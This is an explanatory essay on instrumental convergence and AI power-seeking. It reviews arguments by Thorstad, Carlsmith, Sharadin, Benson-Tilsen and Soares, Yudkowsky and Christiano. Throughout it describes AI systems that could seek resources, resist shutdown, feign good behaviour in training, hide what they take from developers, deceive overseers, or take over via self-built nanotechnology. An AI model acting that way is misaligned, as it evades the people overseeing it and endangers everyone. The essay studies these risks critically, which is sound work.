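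Past good behaviour is weak evidence of what such an agent will do later. While others can still stop it, an agent that wants more resources but thinks it unwise to take them may behave just like one that has no use for them. Either explanation could account for a long record of restraint, but the agent will remain safe after it becomes stronger only if it has no use for more resources or values something else more than the gain from them.

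Omohundro, who wanted machines to have cooperative goals as well as laws, compared the chess robot to a human sociopath. He noted that law enforcement usually keeps sociopaths from causing harm. This works partly because no individual is stronger than the police and the courts, and a machine that kept growing might not stay weaker than them. In the example, an agent of any size that starts with a risk of 1% gains by doubling its resources unless this raises the risk to at least 2%, so its opponents would have to become more powerful along with it.

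## The step from "useful" to "will be pursued"

The agents in these examples hold back only when taking more would put their own goal at risk. People often have other reasons to hold back. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

He separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

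1. Goal realisation. Some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

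In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom makes the first claim and adds that it implies the second. The bank example shows why it doesn't. An agent may not pursue something that would serve one of its goals, because it may have many other goals that it refuses to sacrifice. The third claim goes further still. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

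Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it cares only about chess. To predict the same of a real machine, we have to show that it behaves enough like a maximiser for the usefulness of money to guide its actions, and that nothing else it values outweighs the gain. The third claim also requires that the machine seek enough resources to be catastrophic for people.

### Whether AI systems maximise anything

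The philosopher Adam Bales rejects Omohundro's argument that machines will come to maximise expected utility because agents that don't would be exploited through bad trades. According to Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will avoid such exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do.

Each claim could fail. A powerful machine might still lose out on some trades, just as companies sign bad contracts and stay in business. Omohundro's traveller with circular preferences could foresee the endless journey and stay at home, losing nothing even though no utility function fits her preferences. And a utility function can assign value to anything, including the agent's own conduct. An agent that gives a very low value to any future in which it steals maximises expected utility by not robbing the bank.

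Tarsney assumes in his theorems about power that agents maximise expected utility, but he calls this assumption substantive and is sceptical of the usual argument that optimisation would eliminate every other kind of agent. His results therefore apply to AI systems only if something else makes them maximise expected utility.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tries to do without the assumption. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system doesn't need to have simple or constant goals or maximise expected utility. It only has to be enough like a planner that its behaviour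 can be predicted from its goals.

Bales's doubts about the trading argument don't undermine this version, but "close enough" is vague. Carlsmith himself lists these abstractions among the places where the argument is most likely to mislead. A program might plan the order in which it translates a set of documents without considering whether it could get a second computer. Someone who counts this program as a planner to show that planners will be common can't then assume it would notice that a second computer would be useful.

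Dividing the work among several programs may not avoid the problem. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its long-term strategy. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs plan for higher earnings, though none of them has that goal individually. The company could give some of these jobs to people, who might catch mistakes but would slow the system down.

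### From misalignment to seeking power

Carlsmith's full argument has six premises, about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with the three properties.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
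5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022.

The fourth premise is about *some* misaligned systems, whereas Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents. A few dangerous systems could be enough for a disaster, so Carlsmith's conclusion could be true even if Thorstad's third claim were false. But Thorstad points out that the usual defence of the third and fourth premises relies on convergence. If power were useful for only a few unusual goals, developers could more easily avoid those goals.

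Carlsmith supports the fourth premise with a more limited version of instrumental convergence than Bostrom's. He calls a system fully aligned if faulty objectives would not lead it to behave in unintended ways in any physically possible situation. If a strategically aware planner falls short of this because it is pursuing a faulty objective, he expects that, by default, it would also seek power in unintended ways in some situations. He allows that some of this power-seeking might be fairly harmless, and that the system might never encounter those situations.

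Carlsmith's example is a system that manages an electrical grid for two towns. Because of its faulty objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power unless it also does something like breaking into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisting people who try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith accepts that training might produce a system that never considers such plans. But the system would know enough to see that extra computers would help town A, and it would have to ignore this every time, which he calls "a delicate dance".

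Carlsmith also considers the objection that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He replies that what people seek depends on what they can get. Few people would think it worth devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This reply works if people hold back only because power takes so much effort to get, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's example, in which he could get away with robbing a bank and refuses on moral grounds. Carlsmith agrees that ethical constraints also hold people back, so he needs a separate reason to think that an AI system might lack them.

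Carlsmith gives more weight to circumstances in his later work. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) sets three prerequisites: the system can plan strategically, its motivations extend over long periods, and its incentives make seeking power its most rational choice. The third depends partly on how easy a takeover would be and how well people control the system. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise assumes that a system would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success.

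### How misaligned a system would have to be

Thorstad objects that "misaligned" applies to too many systems. An AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity for that reason. It may be easy to show that developers will deploy systems that are misaligned in this weak sense, but the argument requires systems that would accept human disempowerment in exchange for something else. Thorstad describes two ways a system could be like this.

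In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm. If disempowering humanity should count as a loss of a million units but the agent counts it as a loss of 10, the agent would disempower humanity for a gain of 11.

In rapid swamping, the agent may give the harm its proper weight but value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. For example, an agent that correctly counts disempowering humanity as a loss of a million units, but also counts each paperclip as a gain of one unit, would disempower humanity if doing so let it make an extra billion paperclips.

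Swamping is a particular danger with open-ended objectives, because the achievable gain grows with the agent's abilities. If the green-tea system overvalued each cup by a thousandth of a unit, the error would hardly matter while it managed a café. But if it could make disempowered people drink ten billion extra cups, the error would come to ten million units and outweigh the loss. A small error can therefore become dangerous without any change in the system's values. This partly answers Thorstad, but only for a system whose gains keep adding up. If extra tea could never be worth more than half a million units in total to the system, swamping would be impossible.

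### How training can produce the wrong goals

One possible source of such errors is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something that differs from what they want. Thorstad cites an agent that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Carlsmith describes a system that earned reward for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course and learned to circle the same blocks repeatedly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives every living human tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

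In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is one example. Thorstad mentions another agent, which learned to open chests with keys. When researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doesn't deny that such errors happen or that developers can miss them, but he doubts that they will grow as large as the argument requires, because modern language models understand what people mean quite well. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. It also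 rejected the idea of hoarding keys without opening chests. Thorstad adds that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations, and that no known example is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

This is good evidence that a machine would not misunderstand its instructions as badly as the one in Russell's story. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. A fraudster, for example, must understand honesty well to seem honest. Carlsmith therefore sees the main difficulty as getting a system to pursue the intended goals for their own sake. He imagines training agents to get bananas in a world full of people. The agents might come to understand human wishes very well, and behave perfectly when people paid them in bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

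A model's answer to a question about tumours is therefore not proof of what it would do if it could run the trials. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing its plans. The answer is still some evidence, since a model that recommended the tumours would be more worrying. But we would get better evidence by watching what systems do when a stated value conflicts with a goal they are pursuing.

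Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce the wrong goal even if developers reward exactly the right behaviour. A substitute goal may be simpler to learn. Evolution, for example, selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who want sex and status and who use contraception. A substitute may also give quicker feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make many correct moves before reaching an exit, and developers found it helpful to reward a system for curiosity along the way. Finally, agents with many different goals would have reason to behave well in training if doing so led to deployment and more influence. Developers who select for good behaviour might then get a system that behaves well only to gain that influence.

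He also sees reasons for hope. Once systems are sophisticated enough to understand the criteria, the best performers might be those that care about them for their own sake. Developers could look for situations that reveal bad goals, or learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings. He treats how often the problem would occur as an open empirical question.

The possibility that training misses its target is a good reply to the claim that understanding will keep systems safe. It is a weaker reply to Thorstad's point about degree, because it explains how a system could have the wrong goals but not why they would be wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. The known examples don't settle this, since an agent in a small game can't do catastrophic damage whatever its goals are. A wider range of training situations should help, as Thorstad says, but developers can't safely include a real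 opportunity to take over the world.

### Extreme or moderate resources

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* attacks an earlier step in the argument, the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal. It asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing won't always work as the baseline. In one of Sharadin's examples, a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

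Sharadin's solution is to always state the alternative an action is being compared with. Cooking and eating people *rather than poison* would promote almost any goal a man called Brett might have, since poison would kill him. But this gives nobody a reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only two choices.

Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent will seldom face only those two options. He suggests that people could make the choice rarer still by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. Acquiring extreme resources rather than *moderate* ones would be much more worrying, but it doesn't promote most goals. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone whose goal is to belong to the middle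 class would do worse with the million.

Sharadin also considers a rival account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Counting another grain of sand brings the world closer to one in which an agent has counted them all, but acquiring a warehouse doesn't. He grants that the warehouse might make a complete count more likely, but that reply relies on the first account, which needs an alternative to compare the action with.

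The gum example is a strong objection to the claim that extreme acquisition would serve almost any goal. Bostrom could answer that a million dollars slightly improves the chance of getting the gum, for example if the shop has raised its prices. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources for equally small gains. But such small gains provide only very weak reasons to acquire more, and Sharadin thinks any dangerous reasons of this kind are probably very weak.

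For open-ended goals, Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones and can fail in more devastating ways. An agent might therefore do better to settle for less, even if it could use more.

Whether an agent would do better by seeking extreme resources depends on the odds and the size of the gain. Suppose an agent cares only about how many digits of pi it calculates. With moderate resources, it is certain to calculate a trillion. With extreme resources, it could calculate a thousand trillion, but if it tries to acquire them and fails, it will calculate none. It should try if its chance of success is greater than one in a thousand. Sharadin asks which plan makes success more likely, but that question fits the gum example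 better than this one, because nobody can finish calculating pi. As in Carlsmith's cheque example, a very capable system may need much less effort than a person to acquire extreme resources. But neither the cheque example nor the pi example shows that an agent would try to acquire them if the attempt would violate its other values.

### Instructions to grow

Sharadin also asks why anyone should expect a superintelligent agent to have open-ended goals, since it could just as well have easy or modest ones. One answer is that people have open-ended aims and may give them to machines. Carlsmith expects demand for systems that run factories and companies, manage scientific experiments and pursue political aims over long periods, and expects competition to push towards fuller automation. If people choose the goals, the argument no longer depends on what a random agent would want.

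Thorstad's objection about competing values still applies. Most shareholders who ask for growth also want the firm to obey the law, and a language model would infer that without being told. The danger remains if the system can infer the limit but its goals don't include respecting it, or if the shareholder doesn't want the limit either. In the second case, the system might do great harm while doing exactly what its owner intended. Carlsmith wouldn't count that as misalignment, and better alignment with the owner wouldn't prevent that harm.

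### Selection

The argument might hold even if most agents are not acquisitive. Suppose a thousand AI systems start with one unit of resources each, and only ten of them try to acquire more. Someone who examined one system at random at the start would have a 99% chance of finding it harmless. But if those ten double their holdings every year while the other 990 keep what they have, after seven years the ten hold 1,280 units, more than all the others together. After ten years they hold 10,240, or about 91% of the total.

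This is a reply to the objection that most possible goals, or most AI systems, wouldn't lead to extreme acquisition. It doesn't matter why the ten systems are acquisitive. They could be following an owner's instructions, or their behaviour could result from a training error, and they don't have to be strict maximisers.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on the philosopher Nick Land to make a bolder claim. It argues that values change in a definite direction as minds improve, and that drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition are more than tools for serving arbitrary final goals. The example of the thousand systems doesn't require this, because the 990 can keep their original values and still end up with a small share of the resources.

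But the ten must be able to keep what they acquire, and they must keep seeking more as they grow. People can interfere with both. A company that finds its system taking unauthorised computing power can shut it down, and customers may prefer a competitor's system that stays within its limits. Carlsmith notes that evolution wasn't trying to prevent humans from seeking power, whereas AI developers can try to prevent it in their systems. He expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that developers can observe. If they can observe nearly all of it, selection will favour restraint. If they can't, selection may also favour systems that hide what they take.

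Selection also doesn't show how much the successful systems would take from people. The ten systems in the example could hold 91% of the resources that AI systems own while people still owned nearly everything else.

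## Indifference rather than hostility

A machine can take what people need without hating them. The best-known statement of this point is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI he describes neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

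### The remark in its context

Yudkowsky (2006) leads up to the remark with an argument about speed. He points out that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as a human one, which would get through a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Human hands would be far too slow for it, so it would have a reason to look for faster tools. Yudkowsky imagines it designing proteins, ordering the DNA for them by email, and getting someone to mix the vials that arrive, either by paying or by tricking them. The proteins form a crude machine, which helps to build better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He guesses that this might take a week.

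An AI with that technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, without robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Yudkowsky argues that this would kill people unless the AI specifically took account of what happened to existing patterns such as living things. The remark about atoms follows this argument, so in context it describes a process that uses everything within reach, including people, rather than a machine that seeks out human bodies.

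The scenario depends on a technology that nobody has built. Yudkowsky himself warns that such forecasts are risky, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing to readers.

The idea predates the chapter. In the mailing-list post *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Brown (1999) quotes an exchange in which he had doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom had replied that if it were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure that its power was ethical. Brown answered that a superintelligence would first work out its own ethics.

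Caplan (2016), an economist debating Yudkowsky, quotes Yudkowsky's later wording, in which the AI is a paperclip maximiser. This version omits love, replaces "something else" with paperclips, and adds that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the maximiser gives up by not using your atoms.

Taken alone, the 2008 sentence describes only what the AI *can* do with your atoms. Concluding that it will do so would be what Yudkowsky had called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary argument that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. The later version adds a motive, opportunity cost, since every atom the maximiser leaves alone means fewer paperclips. This also makes the claim easier to dispute, because that loss can be very small and something else may outweigh it.

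### What indifference means

An agent is indifferent to something if it places no value on the thing itself and cares what happens to it only because of the effect on its other goals. To an observer, indifference can look like hostility, carelessness or a concern too weak to make a difference.

Suppose a farmer could drain a marsh full of frogs and earn £1,000 from wheat grown on the land. Whether he does it depends on how much the drainage costs and what the frogs are worth to him.

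| Farmer | What the frogs' survival is worth to him | He drains the marsh if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Minus £700 | £1,700 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | £1,000 |
| Slightly concerned | £100 | £900 |
| Careless | £5,000, but he hasn't checked for frogs | £1,000, until somebody tells him |

If the drainage costs £400, the frogs die in every case, but different things would save them. Once told about the frogs, the careless farmer would leave the marsh alone even if draining it were free. Telling the indifferent farmer would change nothing, because he stops only when draining is unprofitable. The hostile farmer would pay to drain even land that could never grow wheat. Slight concern for the frogs protects them only when there is little to gain from draining. Thorstad calls this danger catastrophic underweighting.

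Yudkowsky compares an AI of unknown design to natural selection, which isn't friendly, doesn't hate you and won't leave you alone. In his conclusion, he calls nature indifferent rather than cruel, and says people often find this neutrality hard to tell from open hostility. A medieval peasant with tuberculosis died because he had no way of inventing a cure, even though nobody had set him that problem out of malice.

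Hostility also takes more explaining than indifference. An agent that is hostile in the sense of the table needs a final goal that gives people's welfare a negative value, while an indifferent agent only needs a goal that leaves people out, such as winning at chess or making paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks people expect hostility because they imagine other minds as versions of their own. His example is Agent Smith in the film *The Matrix*, a supposedly emotionless program that sneers at humanity with a recognisably human expression of disgust.

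However, Yudkowsky was writing about AI designs that might have less in common with one another than a person has with a petunia. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing may be less alien than that. If GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad reflect its goals at all, those goals include some concern for people. Complete indifference is the simplest case to analyse, but slight or misdirected concern may be more realistic.

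### Three ways to come to harm

An indifferent agent could harm people because it has a use for their bodies, because it has a use for the land and energy they live on, or because it sees them as a threat. Taken literally, the remark about atoms covers only the first reason, which is the weakest of the three.

Human bodies are a poor source of both iron and energy. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for roughly four paperclips. The iron in everyone alive comes to some 30,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in about ten minutes. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. A human body holds perhaps 600 million joules, mostly as fat, which is as much as 60 square metres of land receive in a day. All human bodies together hold about as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's land in five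 minutes.

A maximiser might still collect the atoms in human bodies, as Bostrom's "however slightly" implies, but only if collecting them used fewer resources than they yielded. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine is already processing the whole planet, so separating people out might take more effort than including them. Bodies can also be worth more intact. In an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares take from Soares's earlier work, an AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people as test subjects. The tests would require working organs, not loose atoms.

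The same AI might cover the land with robotic laboratories, which is a much stronger reason for concern. A person eats about 10 million joules a day, as much energy as sunlight brings to one square metre in that time. But farms turn well under 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes several hundred square metres. An agent that put solar panels or computers on the fields could starve people without touching any of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that plants and other living matter hold about 100 million joules per square metre of land on average. On these figures, the living matter on land holds thousands of times as much energy as human bodies.

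An agent that is indifferent to people may still have reason to deceive or attack them, as cleverly as any enemy would, while they can switch it off or build a rival to it. Unlike a hostile agent, it has no reason to pursue people once they can no longer interfere and have nothing it can use.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares designed their model partly to test the objection that an agent with no interest in people would ignore them and work elsewhere.

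The model's universe has n regions, each in some state at every step. The agent starts with a set of resources. At each step, it divides its resources among the regions, keeping back any it doesn't want to use, and chooses one action for each region. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions are possible there, though one action, halting, never needs any. The action and the region's present state determine the region's next state and the resources it returns. The agent's new stock is whatever it kept back plus whatever the regions return.

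Only the final state counts, and the agent adds up its value region by region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the value the agent places on it. The agent carries out whichever possible plan gives the highest total. Let h be the region where people live. The agent is indifferent to h if every state of h has the same value for it:

Uₕ(s) = Uₕ(s′) for all states s and s′

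This agent's total is the same whether h ends up as a city or a desert, so anything the agent does there is purely instrumental.

The regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. The agent therefore has a reason to act in region h only if it values the state of h or can get resources there to use elsewhere.

### Free and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it returns no resources beyond those the agent put in. A "cheap lunch" is a harvest that returns everything the agent put in at each step and, at some point, also produces something new. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

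Suppose the agent's plan takes only null actions in h, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources the plan leaves idle. Their lemma shows that the agent can add the cheap lunch without lowering its total. The proof follows the resources step by step. The cheap lunch borrows only what nothing else is using and returns all of it, so every other region can receive exactly what it would have received before and end in the same state. The state of h may change, but an indifferent agent gives every state of h the same value, so the total stays the same.

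This directly implies the first theorem, that at least one of the best plans harvests h. A free lunch can be added to any plan, so when one is available, the theorem holds whatever the agent values in the other regions.

The theorems on when every best plan harvests h compare two totals for the regions outside it. Let u be the best total the agent can reach there with nothing from h, and let v be a total it can reach using what a cheap lunch in h supplies. For an indifferent agent, the condition is:

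v > u

For an agent that does care about h, let d be the largest difference that the state of h can make to its total. The condition becomes:

v > u + d

### An example in which concern is not enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which takes no energy to start, yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

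In a small example, people live in a region with cells 1 0 1 1, and the only other region has cells 0 0 0 0 and a weight of 1. If the agent stays out of the people's region, it has to burn two of the outside cells to turn the other two into 1s, so u is 2. If it instead burns all four of the people's cells, it can turn every outside cell into a 1, so v is 4. The best plan depends on the weight the agent gives to the people's region.

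| Weight on the people's region | How their region ends up | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X X | 4 |
| 0.4 | X X X X | 4 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 9 |

With a weight of 0, the agent is indifferent to the people's region and burns everything. With a weight of 0.4, it values each 1 in that region, but the region's state can change the agent's total by at most 1.6. Since 4 is greater than 2 + 1.6, the agent still burns everything.

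With a weight of 2, the agent no longer wants to burn the region, and the condition for harvesting fails. But it still changes the region, burning two outside cells for energy and using one unit to turn the people's 0 into a 1. If they liked their region as it was, perhaps because the 0 was a park and the 1s were car parks, they have lost it. The agent cares a great deal about the region, but about the wrong feature of it.

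Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove similar results for larger cases. If the regions outside h start with at least as many 0s as h has cells, an indifferent agent burns every cell in h, or all but one. If it left two cells unburned, it could always do better. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent can burn one of the two cells and use the energy to change that 0 to a 1. If none remains, h can't have supplied enough energy to change all the original 0s, so the agent must have burned a cell elsewhere. Burning a cell in h instead would have left another 1 outside. An agent that values h leaves at most one 0 there, and burns every other cell in the region or sets it to 1.

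In intermediate cases, whether a particular cell survives can depend on what other resources happen to be available. An agent that would consume a 1 in one region to improve a more important region will spare it if a 0 elsewhere is a better resource. This protection is weak, because the 1 survives only as long as the alternative lasts.

They conclude that designers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals that reflect what people want for the places they live in. The example supports this for agents like the one in the model, but the Bit Universe offers unusually bleak choices. Every cell is either fuel or something to set to 1, and the agent never makes a mistake or meets resistance.

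### How much depends on the assumptions

The general theorems prove less than the Bit Universe example suggests. They show only that the agent takes at least one productive action in h, and installing a single solar panel in an empty desert would count. Total stripping follows only if further harvesting keeps improving the result elsewhere, as it does in the Bit Universe until the agent runs out of 0s to change. An agent with an easily satisfied goal might take one panel's worth of energy and stop.

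The model also treats regions as separate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that nature has no such boundaries, and dropping them could make matters better or worse for people. Smoke and waste heat drift, so an agent that never entered h could still make it uninhabitable. But damage can also spread from h to places the agent values, which would give it a reason to be careful in h that the model leaves out. Because the model adds up a separate value for each region, it also can't represent an agent that values a forest only as long as somebody is alive to walk in it.

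Solar panels don't quite fit the formal definition of a cheap lunch, which requires each step to return everything it uses. A panel takes time to return the energy used to build it. This gap is probably easy to close, since the lemma should still hold if nothing else needs the energy before then. But an agent may need the energy sooner, and then the harvest would take energy away from its other plans. If people sabotage the panels, the agent may never recover the energy. In that case, the harvest isn't a cheap lunch, and the theorems no longer imply that the agent has a reason to begin it.

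Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that stripping a region as rich in energy as the Earth's surface is very unlikely to use more resources than it yields. They also reject the reply that there is far more energy in space, because an agent that can collect sunlight near the asteroids still gains by collecting it here as well, unless doing both uses more resources than the second source adds. This argument is sound but incomplete. The figures for sunlight and living matter measure only what the agent could gain. The resources it would have to use depend mostly on how people respond, which the model barely covers.

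The model contains only one agent. People can appear in it as part of how region h responds to the agent's actions, so they can make a harvest fail, as long as the agent can predict this. But they can't leave h to cut a cable in another region, and they can't ally with a second machine or threaten to retaliate next year. They can make the agent an offer that depends on its behaviour only as another predictable response. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list rivalry between similarly powerful agents among the things a better model should explain. Their result is therefore most informative about an agent so much stronger than everybody else that it can treat people as part of its environment.

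## Whether an indifferent AI would take, trade or leave humans alone

An AI that places no value on people might still leave them their land and sunlight if it had plenty of both elsewhere, could gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, or judged a fight too risky.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth is a very small part of the solar system, which some writers find reassuring. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Frank Tipler claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, quoted by a reader commenting on a blog post by Caplan, expects very clever machines to be interested mainly in one another. He also points out that people are much cleverer than ants but haven't exterminated them.

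Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the argument from abundance in a 2024 Twitter thread. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap of that size to keep Earth warm and lit, and would lose that share of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. The fact that Arnault could easily afford it is no reason to expect him to pay.

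Write p for the share of its income that the AI would lose by leaving the gap, and c for the largest share it would give up for the sake of people on Earth. It leaves the gap if:

c > p, where p = 0.00000000045

For an indifferent AI, c is zero, so it closes the gap however small p is, and Earth freezes without the AI touching anybody. This is consistent with how people treat ants. They leave most ants alone because clearing them away would take more effort than it is worth, but a builder who wants the ground under a nest doesn't look for another site.

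The argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky answers doubts about this with an imagined AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would regard that as a failure and build another AI. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep building more capable systems, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to want sunlight for themselves, because a firm can also make money from a system that works hard on bounded tasks.

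### What slight concern would buy

An AI would give up little by sparing Earth, which can also support the opposite conclusion. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should quantify what the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month.

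Very slight concern for people would be enough for an AI to give up so little. If it were willing to give up a millionth of its income for them, that would be more than 2,000 times the value of Earth's sunlight. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

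Yudkowsky could accept this arithmetic. He says of Arnault that almost everything depends on the words "if he wanted to", and he aimed his argument only at people who rely on the size of the solar system. The disagreement is about whether c is zero. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, many of which could lead an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He allows that an AI could also slightly prefer that people die.

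Arnault's behaviour supports both sides. A reader of Yudkowsky's thread notes that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. But Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion causes, and there are many more possible causes than that. A generous AI would therefore help humans only if they were among the causes it chose. Humans seem a less arbitrary choice than a stranger asking for $77, because they built the AI and it may have learned from their writing.

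An AI's slight concern could also be for something other than actual humans. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he thinks it might then build an improved imitation and let the originals die. Even an AI that cared about the originals might not leave them their planet. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted only to keep those bodies alive could do so with much less energy than it would give up by letting that sunlight through, and it could take the farms, forests and seas.

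An AI that spared people could also have to guard against them. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them all. Shulman answers that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person without using much more energy than the people themselves use.

Competition between AI systems is harder to dismiss, and Christiano thinks it is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Suppose two equally large systems are racing for territory and each doubles in size every week. If one stops growing for four weeks to keep Earth habitable, its rival becomes 16 times as large. If they then divide the territory in proportion to their size, the one that waited gets a seventeenth of it instead of half. An AI without rivals would lose very little from the same delay.

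Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its online companion gives open-ended preferences as a reason such a machine would want the universe's resources for itself. If Christiano is right that an AI could have such preferences and still care slightly about people, the preferences alone don't show that it would kill everyone. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions nearer 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would kill a large share of people but probably not cause extinction. It warns that the subject is very speculative and argues that moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't much change what anyone does now.

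### Trading with people

An AI that did not care about people might still want what they make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two early versions of this argument. Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical.

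The argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that explains why two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making either steel or food, and each has a use for both goods.

| Worker | Steel per hour | Food per hour | Steel given up for each unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

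The AI is better at making both food and steel, but the human gives up less steel to make each unit of food. In an hour, she can make either 2 units of food or 1 unit of steel. If she makes the food and trades each unit for 0.75 units of steel, she ends up with 1.5 units of steel instead of 1. The AI gives her 1.5 units of steel for food it could have made itself only by giving up 2 units of steel, so it gains 0.5.

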